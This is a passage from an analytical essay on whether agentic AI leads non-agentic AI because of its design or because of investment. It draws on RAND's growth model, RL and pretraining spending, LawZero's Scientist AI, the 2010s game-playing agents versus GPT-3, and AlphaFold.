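| 1 | 1,023 | $1,023 | $10 | $1,033 |
| 2 | 62 | $62 | $20 | $82 |
| 3 | 28 | $28 | $30 | $58 |
| 5 | 15 | $15 | $50 | $65 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 | $100 | $110 |

With two batches, for example, 31 evenly spaced tests narrow the search to 32 versions, and another 31 tests find the right one. The engineer's cheapest plan uses three batches and costs $58. An agent that runs the 10 tests itself costs $10, if nobody has to supervise or check it. It saves $30 of the engineer's time and $18 for 18 extra tests, which are worth running only because that time is expensive. Testing one version at a time would cost $20 in total if each batch took $1 of the engineer's time, and the agent would have no advantage if batches took none.

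The second batch alone removes 94% of the tests, so a person who returns to the tool once gets most of the benefit of adapting. Gwern mentions a similar result about queues, where comparing two queues instead of joining one at random gives nearly all the gain. Adapting can also be expensive. Barak and Talgam-Cohen warn that repeated follow-up questions and checks with an AI agent can quickly raise costs, often for little extra benefit.

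When a task needs thousands of steps, though, it is impractical for a person to take part in each one. Gwern's example is a robot arm that has to learn to grip an object. Random movements almost never succeed, so a dataset of them would contain hardly any successes. The learner has to try its best guess, see what happens and try a better one, over and over. A person could in principle approve each attempt, but that would be far too slow. In tasks like this, better recommendations would not remove the advantage of acting without approval. How many commercial tasks are like this, and how much human time agents save in them, are empirical questions.

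### RAND's growth model

Economists can also use theory to estimate what would be at stake if agents could replace people. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) modelled two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only makes people more productive. In "Agent World", AI systems can do the work of employees and researchers by themselves, and the economy gets more of them by investing in computing power.

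Both economies grow partly by producing new ideas, which raise the productivity of all workers. Let H be the number of human researchers and M the number of AI researchers. The effective research effort R is:

- in Tool World: R = (1 + ψ_tool) · H
- in Agent World: R = H + ψ_agent · M

Sytsma let ψ_tool vary from 0.1 to 0.9, so tools can raise a researcher's output by at most 90%. ψ_agent, the productivity of one AI researcher relative to a human, ranges from 1 to 20. Sytsma describes the evidence for the tool range as limited and calls the agent range "highly speculative". With these ranges, 1,000 researchers with the best possible tools do the work of 1,900, while the same 1,000 people and a million AI researchers do the work of at least 1,001,000.

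Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain numbers at random from their ranges. On average, Agent World grew by 5.8% a year and Tool World by 2.0%, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. The median difference was lower, at 2.6 points, because a few runs with explosive growth pulled up the average. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, and then only by about 0.1 points a year. In those runs, Agent World had inefficient agents and too little computing power.

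Sytsma calls the faster growth of Agent World "unsurprising", because the model defines Tool World as limited by human population growth and removes that limit in Agent World. Tool World's formulas for output and research also leave out computing power, so doubling the investment in it would not produce better tools. In terms of the earlier split, the model assumes that V_N(I_A) equals V_N(I_N), which sets the investment part of the gap to zero. In Agent World, the share of output that goes into computing power is one of the strongest influences on how far ahead the economy gets.

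The two worlds differ in generality as well as agency. Agent World has AI with at least human-level general ability, while Tool World has a variety of narrow systems. A highly capable general system that only gave advice, such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, would belong to neither. Sytsma also assumes that AI workers are perfect substitutes for human workers and that developers have solved the safety problems. Sytsma accepts that the simplifications probably exaggerate the benefits of agents.

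The model is more useful for estimating what a society would lose by restricting AI to tools. Sytsma calculates that the benefits the model leaves out, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for Tool World's slower growth through 2045. A government that accepted the model's assumptions could weigh that figure against the risks of agents. The 3.8 points would not help it decide whether to fund better non-agentic AI, because the model assumes that such funding would achieve nothing.

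## How much has been invested in each kind of AI?

The neglect explanation is right only if non-agentic AI has received much less investment than agentic AI. Investment includes anything that improves a technology or makes it easier to adopt: computing power, training data, researchers, supporting software, benchmarks and customers' habits. AI companies publish figures for only some of these and rarely separate agentic from non-agentic work.

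### Computing power

Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

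These totals don't show how much went to agents. The split between pretraining and RL gives some idea, but only if agency means training by reward. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of pretraining. Much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pretraining. GPT-4.5 increased it by another factor of 10, but OpenAI soon retired that model, and the leading companies turned to RL instead.

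In June 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis still described the laboratories' spending on RL as "generally small", especially compared with pretraining. By January 2026 two of its analysts reported that the laboratories were concentrating on scaling up RL and that major gains in capability were coming from it (Kourabi and Patel, 2026).

*Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the coding-agent company Cursor, reports that Cursor used 20 times as much RL as for the previous version, starting from the same pretrained model. This later training used more computing power than the original pretraining. Cursor released Composer 2.5 three months later. In *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, Creeta interprets Cursor's launch graphic as showing that about 85% of all the computing power went into Cursor's own training. That figure includes training other than RL, so RL's share must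 be lower. Cursor also built Composer 2.5 on a free model from Moonshot AI, so the ratio may not hold for companies that pretrain their own models.

Even exact final training costs for every released model would leave out most of the spending. Denain and Wu estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of released models. The rest went into experiments, synthetic data and other research. The share that went into final training was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies.

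RL does not always produce agents. OpenAI's o1, which began the current wave of RL, learned from maths and coding problems whose answers could be checked automatically, and a model can solve such problems without running in a loop.

### Practice environments for agents

Spending on RL environments is easier to classify. An environment is software in which a model practises a task. In a typical coding environment, the model receives a software project with a failing test and can read files, edit them and run the code. A grader then scores the attempt, usually by running the tests, and training reinforces what the successful attempts did. The model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, so developers look for tasks it solves at least 2–3% of the time.

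Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories about this market. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each. A copy of a simple website for agents to practise on costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Demand was first for coding and maths tasks, and is now growing for office work such as filing expense reports.

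Estimates of total spending on RL environments vary widely. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic paid vendors of coding and computer-use environments tens of millions of dollars a year. Anthropic had only discussed the larger figure, which may also include environments it builds itself. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of computing power.

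Other suppliers have responded to the same demand. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which prepares training data for several large companies, now works mostly on RL. Software companies such as Shopify and Stripe have formed partnerships with OpenAI that probably help its agents use their products. Amazon, by contrast, has blocked most agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent. Investors have also funded agent companies directly. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, raised $2.3 billion in a single round in November 2025.

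### Spending on prediction

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and it is the largest investment in prediction. If RL was still a small expense in mid-2025, pretraining must have accounted for most of the computing power used in language models' final training runs up to then.

Recommender and ranking systems, which decide which videos, posts and advertisements people see, probably also receive a lot of investment, but their owners don't usually report what they cost. Mark Zuckerberg said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta had worked out how many chips it needed to recommend videos and rank posts, and then ordered twice as many. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) tentatively estimates that most of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading laboratories. Recommenders use some of that power, but so do many other kinds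 of software. Some recommenders, such as YouTube's, learn by reward, so they count as non-agentic only because people still choose what to watch.

Scientific predictors have attracted large sums too. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind's work on the protein predictor AlphaFold, raised $600 million in March 2025. That figure excludes the cost of the decades of publicly funded laboratory work behind the protein data used to train AlphaFold. Biologists also regularly use such tools. Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, and a slightly larger share acknowledge using specialised tools like AlphaFold.

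Companies that sell general forecasts seem to be much smaller. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026) reports that Sooth Labs was raising about $50 million to forecast geopolitical and market events for businesses.

### How Scientist AI would work

None of this spending was meant to produce a general-purpose system that stays non-agentic as it becomes more capable. Bengio's Scientist AI is the best-known proposal for such a system. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) divides understanding into forming hypotheses about how the world works and using those hypotheses to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the latest version of the design, in which an Explainer proposes relevant hypotheses and a Predictor estimates probabilities.

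The Predictor receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the answer is 0.05. The Predictor's answer Q(y | x) should approximate P(y | x, D), the probability that statement y is true given context x and the training data D.

The Predictor can answer immediately, or it can first consider hypotheses from the Explainer. In an example with invented numbers, a doctor asks whether a patient will recover within a week, and the Explainer proposes that the infection is bacterial. The Predictor gives this hypothesis a probability of 60%. It estimates a 90% chance of recovery if the infection is bacterial and 40% if it isn't. The probability of recovery is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, and the doctor can see which hypothesis it depends on. When there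 are many possible hypotheses, the system averages over a small sample.

The Scientist AI differs from a chatbot in its training data as well as its output. Bengio gives the example of a job candidate who says "I agree with you" in an interview. A language model learns to produce such sentences. The Scientist AI's training data would record only that the candidate said it, which is true whether or not the candidate agrees, and the Predictor would have to infer why. Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualisation and hope it will stop the Predictor from imitating the goals and deceptions in human writing.

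They also require that training never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the result of a match. The footballer can make sure the prediction is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. To remove this incentive, developers would score the Predictor only against a fixed set of data. This rules out RL that rewards a system for bringing about preferred outcomes, so LawZero could not use most RL environments in the usual way. It could perhaps still add records of what happened in them to the data.

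The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm. In another of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm. The guardrail compares the 30% risk with the risk of not answering, and withholds the prediction.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. But they give requirements for contextualisation without a finished algorithm, and they accept that their condition on training is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. They also say that competitive performance depends on separate assumptions. A funder therefore cannot use their safety proof to estimate how V_N, the value of non-agentic AI, would rise with more money.

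### What LawZero had built by late 2026

LawZero had $30 million at launch, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Its first donors included Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). By August 2025 it had raised more than $35 million, including a grant from the Gates Foundation to develop benchmarks and algorithms, according to Hemmadi's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (2025). In July 2026 it had about 40 staff, and Nvidia donated computing resources.

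The C$300 million from Canada and Germany is a large increase in funding for LawZero. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports that Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million. LawZero plans to spend the money on researchers, its own computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin. The total is a little over US$200 million, or about four days of OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026.

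In late November 2026, LawZero's published work was largely theory. The experimental paper featured on its research page tested whether existing language models could detect disturbances to their own internal activity. It used models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, not Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that month that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, found that LawZero had not yet decided what it would sell. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail for other companies' models, but one executive thought it might end up with an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude.

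Even the current value of Scientist AI, V_N(I_N), is unknown, so nobody can yet say how far it lags behind agents at a given task, let alone how much of the lag more money would remove.

### Two ways of counting

Whether non-agentic AI has been neglected depends on what counts as non-agentic. The term can cover every system trained to predict or used only to advise, or it can mean just the general-purpose systems designed to stay non-agentic.

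| | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic investment | Pretraining, recommenders and scientific predictors. Pretraining alone took most of the computing power for final training runs until at least mid-2025. | LawZero: over US$35 million raised by August 2025, and up to C$300 million promised in September 2026. |
| Agentic investment | RL, environments and agent companies. RL spending was "generally small" in mid-2025 and has grown quickly since. | The development of leading general-purpose models, including their pretraining: about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026 alone. |
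| Claim of neglect it supports | At most, that new money has recently moved away from prediction. | That investors have put very little into this kind of design. |

On the broad count, neglect of non-agentic AI cannot explain any of the agents' lead for most of the period. If non-agentic AI has received more investment than agentic AI, cutting its investment to the agents' level would not improve it, so V_N(I_A) would be no higher than V_N(I_N).

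But this treats pretraining as if it helped only non-agentic AI, when agents use it too. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better pretraining improved the results of later RL. If both kinds of AI get credit for the same pretraining, the difference in investment is the money spent afterwards. For Composer 1.5, that later training more than doubled the total computing power used.

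The narrow count shows a huge difference in investment, but it is sensitive to small changes in the definition. In March 2026 the AI researcher Yann LeCun raised $1.03 billion for his company Advanced Machine Intelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Including it would more than quadruple the narrow total, but it probably doesn't belong there, because the company wants its technology to navigate the real world, which suggests agents. The narrow count also leaves out other people's spending that helps LawZero. According to TRT World, Bengio said that LawZero would use open-source models in training its system, so it would benefit from pretraining that someone else had paid for.

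Advocates of the neglect explanation therefore have good reason to say that investors have neglected general-purpose systems designed to stay non-agentic, but they would be wrong to say the same of prediction. Investors also neglect ideas that don't work, so their neglect of these systems doesn't show that Scientist AI would be competitive if it received more money.

### The hardware lottery

Funding totals can also miss neglect that comes from a lack of suitable tools. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks, whose basic methods existed by the 1980s but ran too slowly on ordinary processors. Neural networks became widely used only after researchers adapted graphics chips designed for video games. In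 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

A funder who had given neural networks and competing methods equal grants in 1990 would have concluded that neural networks were worse, because the chips of the time suited the others better.

This kind of luck hasn't obviously favoured agents. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach between 15% and 35% of their maximum speed in pretraining, and less in RL, where the model spends much of its time generating attempts. A dollar therefore buys fewer calculations for RL than for pretraining. That disadvantage may be shrinking. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

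Scientist AI would probably run well on existing chips, since its Predictor is a neural network. A lack of software and data is more likely to hold it back. A developer training a coding agent can buy environments from a growing number of companies and compare the result with rivals on public benchmarks. LawZero still has to work out how to contextualise its data. Even with the same budget as an agent developer, it would have to spend part of the money on building the missing software and data, and its early results would make the design look worse than it is.

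## Why did reinforcement-learning agents fall behind prediction, 2013–2020?

Agents were also favoured in the 2010s, when DeepMind and OpenAI, two laboratories that openly aimed at general AI, put much of their effort into training them by reward, mostly on games. By 2020 a model that had only learned to predict text could do a much wider range of tasks than any of those agents. This suggests that agents are not better at every level of investment. The laboratories also moved away from agents, so an early lead in investment does not always last.

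The game-playing agents were agentic in all three senses: they learned from reward, ran in a loop, and made moves without human approval. GPT-3, the language model that overtook them, wasn't agentic in any of these senses.

### Atari and Go

The trend began with DQN (Deep Q-Network), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained on seven Atari video games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). DQN received the last four screen images and estimated how much reward would follow each joystick action. It then took the action with the highest estimate, or sometimes a random one to explore. The reward was +1 for any gain in the game's score and −1 for any loss.

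DQN did better than all earlier methods on six of the games and beat an expert human player on three. A 2015 version played 49 games. The developers used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network on each, so nothing DQN learned from Pong carried over to Breakout.

Games that rarely award points remained difficult. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent making random moves almost never reaches the first reward. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), Hosu and Rebedea improved results substantially by starting the agent from positions that human players had reached. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), agents did not succeed across 57 Atari games until 2020.

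AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. At each move it searched through possible continuations. Training adjusted its network to predict the moves this search selected and the eventual winner. MIRI (2017), formerly the Singularity Institute, noted that AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play.

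AlphaZero then applied a similar method to chess and shogi as well as Go. *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* (2018) calls AlphaZero a breakthrough because of this wider range, since the earlier versions had solved only Go. But AlphaZero still had to be trained from scratch for each game.

### Universe

OpenAI wanted agents that could apply their experience from one task to the next. *Universe* (2016), its announcement of a new training platform, pointed out that AlphaGo couldn't play a different board game just from an explanation of the rules. OpenAI blamed the usual way of training agents, which started each one from scratch and let it "twitch randomly" through tens of millions of trials.

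Universe let an agent use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. It came with about a thousand environments, including browser games and simple web tasks such as clicking a particular button or replying to an e-mail. The aim was to train a single agent on many of them until it could quickly master new ones. In his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2016), who then worked at OpenAI, took the effort put into Universe as a sign that AI's "new strategic battleground" was environments and computation rather than static datasets.

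The first results were modest. One agent learned Pong in an hour and played much better than people at the same high speed, and others learned racing games. In some web tasks, agents trained by reward had trouble finding the reward, but they succeeded when developers trained them to copy recordings of people doing the task.

In OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), Christopher Hesse, John Schulman and others wrote that engineering problems had kept them from getting good results with Universe. The environments could run only in real time and did not wait for the agent to act, and the software often misread the score on the screen. OpenAI replaced Universe with Gym Retro, a platform built on classic console games.

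Better software did not solve the problem of transfer. The contest tested algorithms on new levels of the game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. After about 18 hours of play on each new level, they scored far below people who had practised on other levels for two hours and then played each new one for an hour. OpenAI nearly doubled one standard algorithm's score on the new levels by training it on the other levels first, but it remained well below human performance. Universe's engineering faults therefore explain only part of its failure.

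### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

OpenAI's largest project with game-playing agents was OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team trained it through self-play over ten months. In a game of about 45 minutes, the agent takes some 20,000 steps. A reward only at the end would have given it very little to learn from, so team members who knew the game also wrote rewards for intermediate events such as collecting resources. The paper reports that these extra rewards were important for successful training.

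In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although that figure includes the many games that the human players abandoned. It could use only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and hand-written scripts made some of its decisions, such as the order in which it bought items.

OpenAI Five's skill did not transfer easily even to new versions of the same game. Dota 2's publisher kept changing the rules, and the team kept changing the network. To avoid starting again each time, the team developed techniques, which they called surgery, for transferring the old skill to a modified network, and used them more than 20 times. They then trained a new agent from scratch on the final version of the game, using about a fifth of the computing power, and it won over 98% of its games against the old one. Berner and colleagues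 concluded that the repeatedly modified agent had levelled off below what training from scratch could achieve.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, developed at the same time, reached professional level in the strategy game StarCraft II but could do nothing else. It trained against a league of other agents, some of which were trained to beat particular opponents, and used statistics from human games to guide its choice of what to build.

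### From GPT to GPT-3

In 2018, the year it began training OpenAI Five, OpenAI also published GPT, a language model with about 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT learned to predict the next word in a large body of text. OpenAI then adapted it to each task with further training, typically on thousands of examples.

GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, was an attempt to do without this second step. Users described a task in ordinary text, and the model continued the text. The results were mostly poor: it correctly answered 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

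Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, then made the model over 100 times larger. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and still learned by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), this time from 300 billion tokens. It answered 14.6% of Natural Questions correctly when given only an instruction, and 29.9% when its input also included some worked examples. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, it scored 71.2%, more than earlier models that also answered from memory but had trained on the task. Without further training, GPT-3 could also translate, do three-digit arithmetic and unscramble words.

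GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another. Brown and colleagues were also unsure whether it learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognised them from its training text. If it mostly recognised them, the range of tasks it could do came largely from the variety of things people write about. Either way, it could attempt a new task as soon as a user described it, which no game-playing agent could do. Agents were still far better at their own games, so prediction overtook them only as a route to general ability.

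### Which side had more computing power

OpenAI measures training in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

| System | Training signal | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Self-play, guided by search | about 1,700 |
| OpenAI Five (2018–2019) | Self-play, with hand-written intermediate rewards | 770 ± 50 |
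| GPT-3 (2020) | The next token of text | about 3,650 |

Berner and colleagues published the figure for OpenAI Five, and the other two are calculated here. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) puts AlphaGo Zero at 300,000 times the computing power of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that used 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, which gives 1,740 petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and training roughly triples that to six operations. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the total is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 operations, or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed for its estimates to be accurate only to within a factor of two or three, so AlphaGo Zero may have used as much computing power as GPT-3.

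An outside estimate in the post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* put AlphaStar's training compute at about the level of AlphaGo Zero's. A commenter found an error in the chip count, and the corrected estimate is about 700 petaflop/s-days.

Before GPT-3, training the largest agents took far more computing power than training the best-known language models. OpenAI estimated that the original transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design GPT adopted, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train. AlphaGo Zero, from the same year, took nearly 20,000 times as much. RoBERTa-Large, a leading language model of 2019, took about 50 petaflop/s-days, roughly a fifteenth of OpenAI Five's total.

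Prediction was producing more general systems than reward training, even with far less computing power. The full GPT-3 used more computing power than either agent in the table, but Brown and colleagues also trained smaller versions. One with 2.7 billion parameters took about 50 petaflop/s-days, a small fraction of what OpenAI Five used, and it could already pick up tasks from examples in its input. It also beat a 17-billion-parameter model that had held the previous best result on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

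Until 2019, reinforcement-learning agents were probably better funded than prediction at the laboratories aiming for general AI. In May 2020, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* still named game playing alongside language modelling as the areas drawing the most attention and investment. Nobody has comparable figures for the whole industry, which was also paying for translation, speech recognition and advertising systems. Google's 2016 translation model alone took about 79 petaflop/s-days to train.

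The comparison also covers only one training run per system, and it counts different kinds of work. An agent that learns by self-play has to use computing power to play the games it learns from, while a language model's developers download text that people have already written.

### How much a reward teaches

Mnih and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that reinforcement learning is difficult because an agent has to learn from a reward that is often "sparse, noisy and delayed". The delay can be thousands of steps, whereas a model learning from labelled examples gets the right answer with each one.

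Suppose a web task takes ten clicks, each on one of four buttons, and the agent gets a reward only if all ten are right. There are 4^10 possible sequences, so an agent clicking at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Help besides this reward makes the search much shorter.

| What the agent gets | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| A reward after ten correct clicks | about 1,000,000 on average |
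| The same reward, but starting partway through a recording of a person doing the task | about 200 on average |
| A reward after each correct click | at most 31 |
| A recording of all ten clicks | 1 |

In the second row, the agent starts after the seventh click and needs about 4^3 = 64 attempts to find the last three. It then starts after the fourth click, after the first, and finally from the beginning, which adds 64 + 64 + 4 attempts. Hosu and Rebedea used the same idea for Montezuma's Revenge. In the third row, which resembles OpenAI Five's intermediate rewards, each wrong click ends the attempt but rules out a button, so the agent fails at most 30 times. Universe's developers used the method in the last row to solve the web tasks that reward training had failed to solve.

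Information theory gives the same result. The correct sequence is one of 2^20 possibilities, so identifying it takes 20 bits. A recording supplies all 20 at once. A random attempt almost always fails, so learning whether it succeeded supplies only about 0.00002 bits on average. Collecting 20 bits at that rate takes about a million attempts.

Self-play avoids part of this problem. An agent playing against a copy of itself wins about half the time, so each result carries close to one bit of information, the most a win or loss can carry. This helps explain why AlphaGo Zero could start from random play. Its search also gave the network something to learn from at every move.

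One bit is still very little for a game of Dota 2 with 20,000 steps. By comparison, GPT-3's average uncertainty about the next word in a standard set of newspaper articles was equivalent to a choice between 20.5 equally likely words, or about 4.4 bits per word (log₂ 20.5). At that rate, 20,000 words of such text would contain about 87,000 bits that even the fully trained GPT-3 failed to predict.

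The ratio of 87,000 to 1 exaggerates the advantage of text, because many of its bits are useless, such as those that encode the name of whoever a reporter happened to interview. Brown and colleagues concede that their training weights every token equally, regardless of how important it is to predict. The result of a Dota 2 game provides only one bit, but that bit measures exactly what the developers wanted the agent to achieve.

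Text has another advantage that the bit count omits. It contains translations, worked sums, computer programs and instructions, which for a huge number of tasks serve the same purpose as the recording in the last row of the table. People wrote all of this for their own reasons, and nobody counted it as investment in AI. So although agents had more computing power, language models had far more human work behind their data, which is left out when investment is measured only in petaflop/s-days.

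### What the episode says about the two explanations

In the earlier notation, the strongest form of the intrinsic view is that V_A(I) exceeds V_N(I) at every level of investment I. If value means the range of tasks a system can do, and I means computing power, the record from 2018 to 2020 contradicts this, but only for agents trained by reward from scratch. Their developers also trained them on games, so we would expect them to learn little else. The record does not contradict Gwern's argument, because it concerns the best possible agent and allows tools to be better at small budgets.

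The episode also counts against the view that an early lead in investment always locks in. OpenAI had spent years building environments and training systems for agents, but it still shifted its focus to prediction, as did many of its people. Tom Brown had collected human demonstrations for Universe, and Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever had worked on its agents. All three later co-wrote the GPT-3 paper.

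Lock-in was unlikely here. Unlike the adopters in Arthur's model, OpenAI could develop both technologies and profit from either. It could also test language models cheaply, because their prediction error fell smoothly as they grew, so small models gave some idea of how a large one would perform. Hardly any customers depended on game-playing agents. Many companies have since built products and working habits around agents, which makes lock-in more plausible now than it was in 2018.

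A third reading is that the agents of the 2010s fell behind because they lacked prior knowledge, not because of agency itself. The projects provide a good deal of evidence for this. AlphaGo and AlphaStar learned from human games, agents that copied people solved web tasks that agents trained on reward alone could not, and agents trained on other Sonic levels scored nearly twice as high on new ones. AlphaGo Zero, the main exception, used no human knowledge, but it played a game with fixed rules, a perfect simulator and an opponent always at its own level. Few tasks outside board games offer all of these.

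Later history also fits this reading. In 2020, Brown and colleagues expected prediction alone to reach its limits. They suggested that useful systems such as virtual assistants might be better thought of as taking "goal-directed actions", and listed reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model as a promising next step. Such training took off in 2024 with OpenAI's o1.

In the ten-click example, pretraining greatly increases how much an agent can learn from the same reward. If a pretrained model has read enough about websites to choose the right button 70% of the time, instead of 25%, it completes 0.7^10, or about 2.8%, of its attempts. That is about the minimum success rate that developers of training environments look for. Each attempt then provides about 0.18 bits of information, roughly 9,000 times as much as an attempt by the agent that clicks at random.

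If this is right, agents fell behind because they lacked one kind of investment, which spending on prediction later supplied. That complicates the claim that today's agents lead because agency is more useful. Agents may well be more useful, but they became so only after developers built large predictors for them to start from.

In a reply to Gwern's essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but argues that tools and agents specialise in different things more than they compete. He thinks training models to predict static data is a hard method to beat for turning computing power into intelligence. By his account, the pretrained part of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, took 99.9% of the computing power, and a light "adapter" turned it into a chatbot.

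That ratio is out of date for at least some agents, such as Cursor's Composer 1.5. A training stage's share of computing power is also a poor measure of how much value it adds. The 0.1% that turned GPT-3.5 into a usable chatbot may have been worth a great deal to its users. To find out what reward training adds, researchers would have to compare it with the same amount of further training on prediction, starting from the same model.

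Barak's argument also concerns how a model acquires its abilities, which is only one of the three senses of agency. Even if a model gets nearly all its abilities from learning to predict, customers may still prefer that it run in a loop and act without approval. GPT-3's success in 2020 is good evidence about how to train a general system, but much weaker evidence that people would rather have a system that only answers.

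## What do AlphaFold and other narrow predictors show?

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known success of non-agentic AI. It doesn't run experiments or decide what to study, yet it beat every rival method in its field. People who think investors have neglected non-agentic AI can cite it as a predictor that got proper support and did very well. How strongly it supports their view depends on what resources it received and whether less famous predictors have done as well.

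### How AlphaFold 2 works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, which takes a protein's sequence and predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen.

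AlphaFold 2 starts by collecting similar sequences from other species. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together, so these sequences contain clues about which parts of the chain are close together. The network uses the clues to estimate how close each pair of amino acids is, and its design encourages geometrically consistent estimates. For example, if A is next to B and B is next to C, then A and C can't be far apart. The network then builds a three-dimensional structure and refines it by passing it through the same steps several times. AlphaFold 2 takes no action between these passes, so they don't make it an agent.

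AlphaFold 2 also gives a confidence score for each amino acid, so biologists know which parts of a predicted structure to trust. On 10,795 protein chains published after its training data, the scores had a correlation of 0.76 with actual accuracy.

DeepMind trained the network on structures released by April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of structures that biologists had found by experiment. Training adjusted the network to reduce the error between the predicted and measured positions of atoms. DeepMind then used a first model to predict structures for about 356,000 more sequences, and trained new models from scratch on a mixture of 75% predicted structures and 25% experimental ones. The network never learned from the results of its own actions.

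### The CASP contests

Every two years, researchers test their methods for predicting protein structures in a blind contest called CASP. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers typically give each group the sequences of proteins whose structures are new and unpublished, and the group has three weeks to return its predictions.

DeepMind first entered in 2018, at CASP13, with an earlier and quite different AlphaFold. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that it won with a summed z-score of 52.8, against 36.6 for the next group. (A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which an entry beats the average.)

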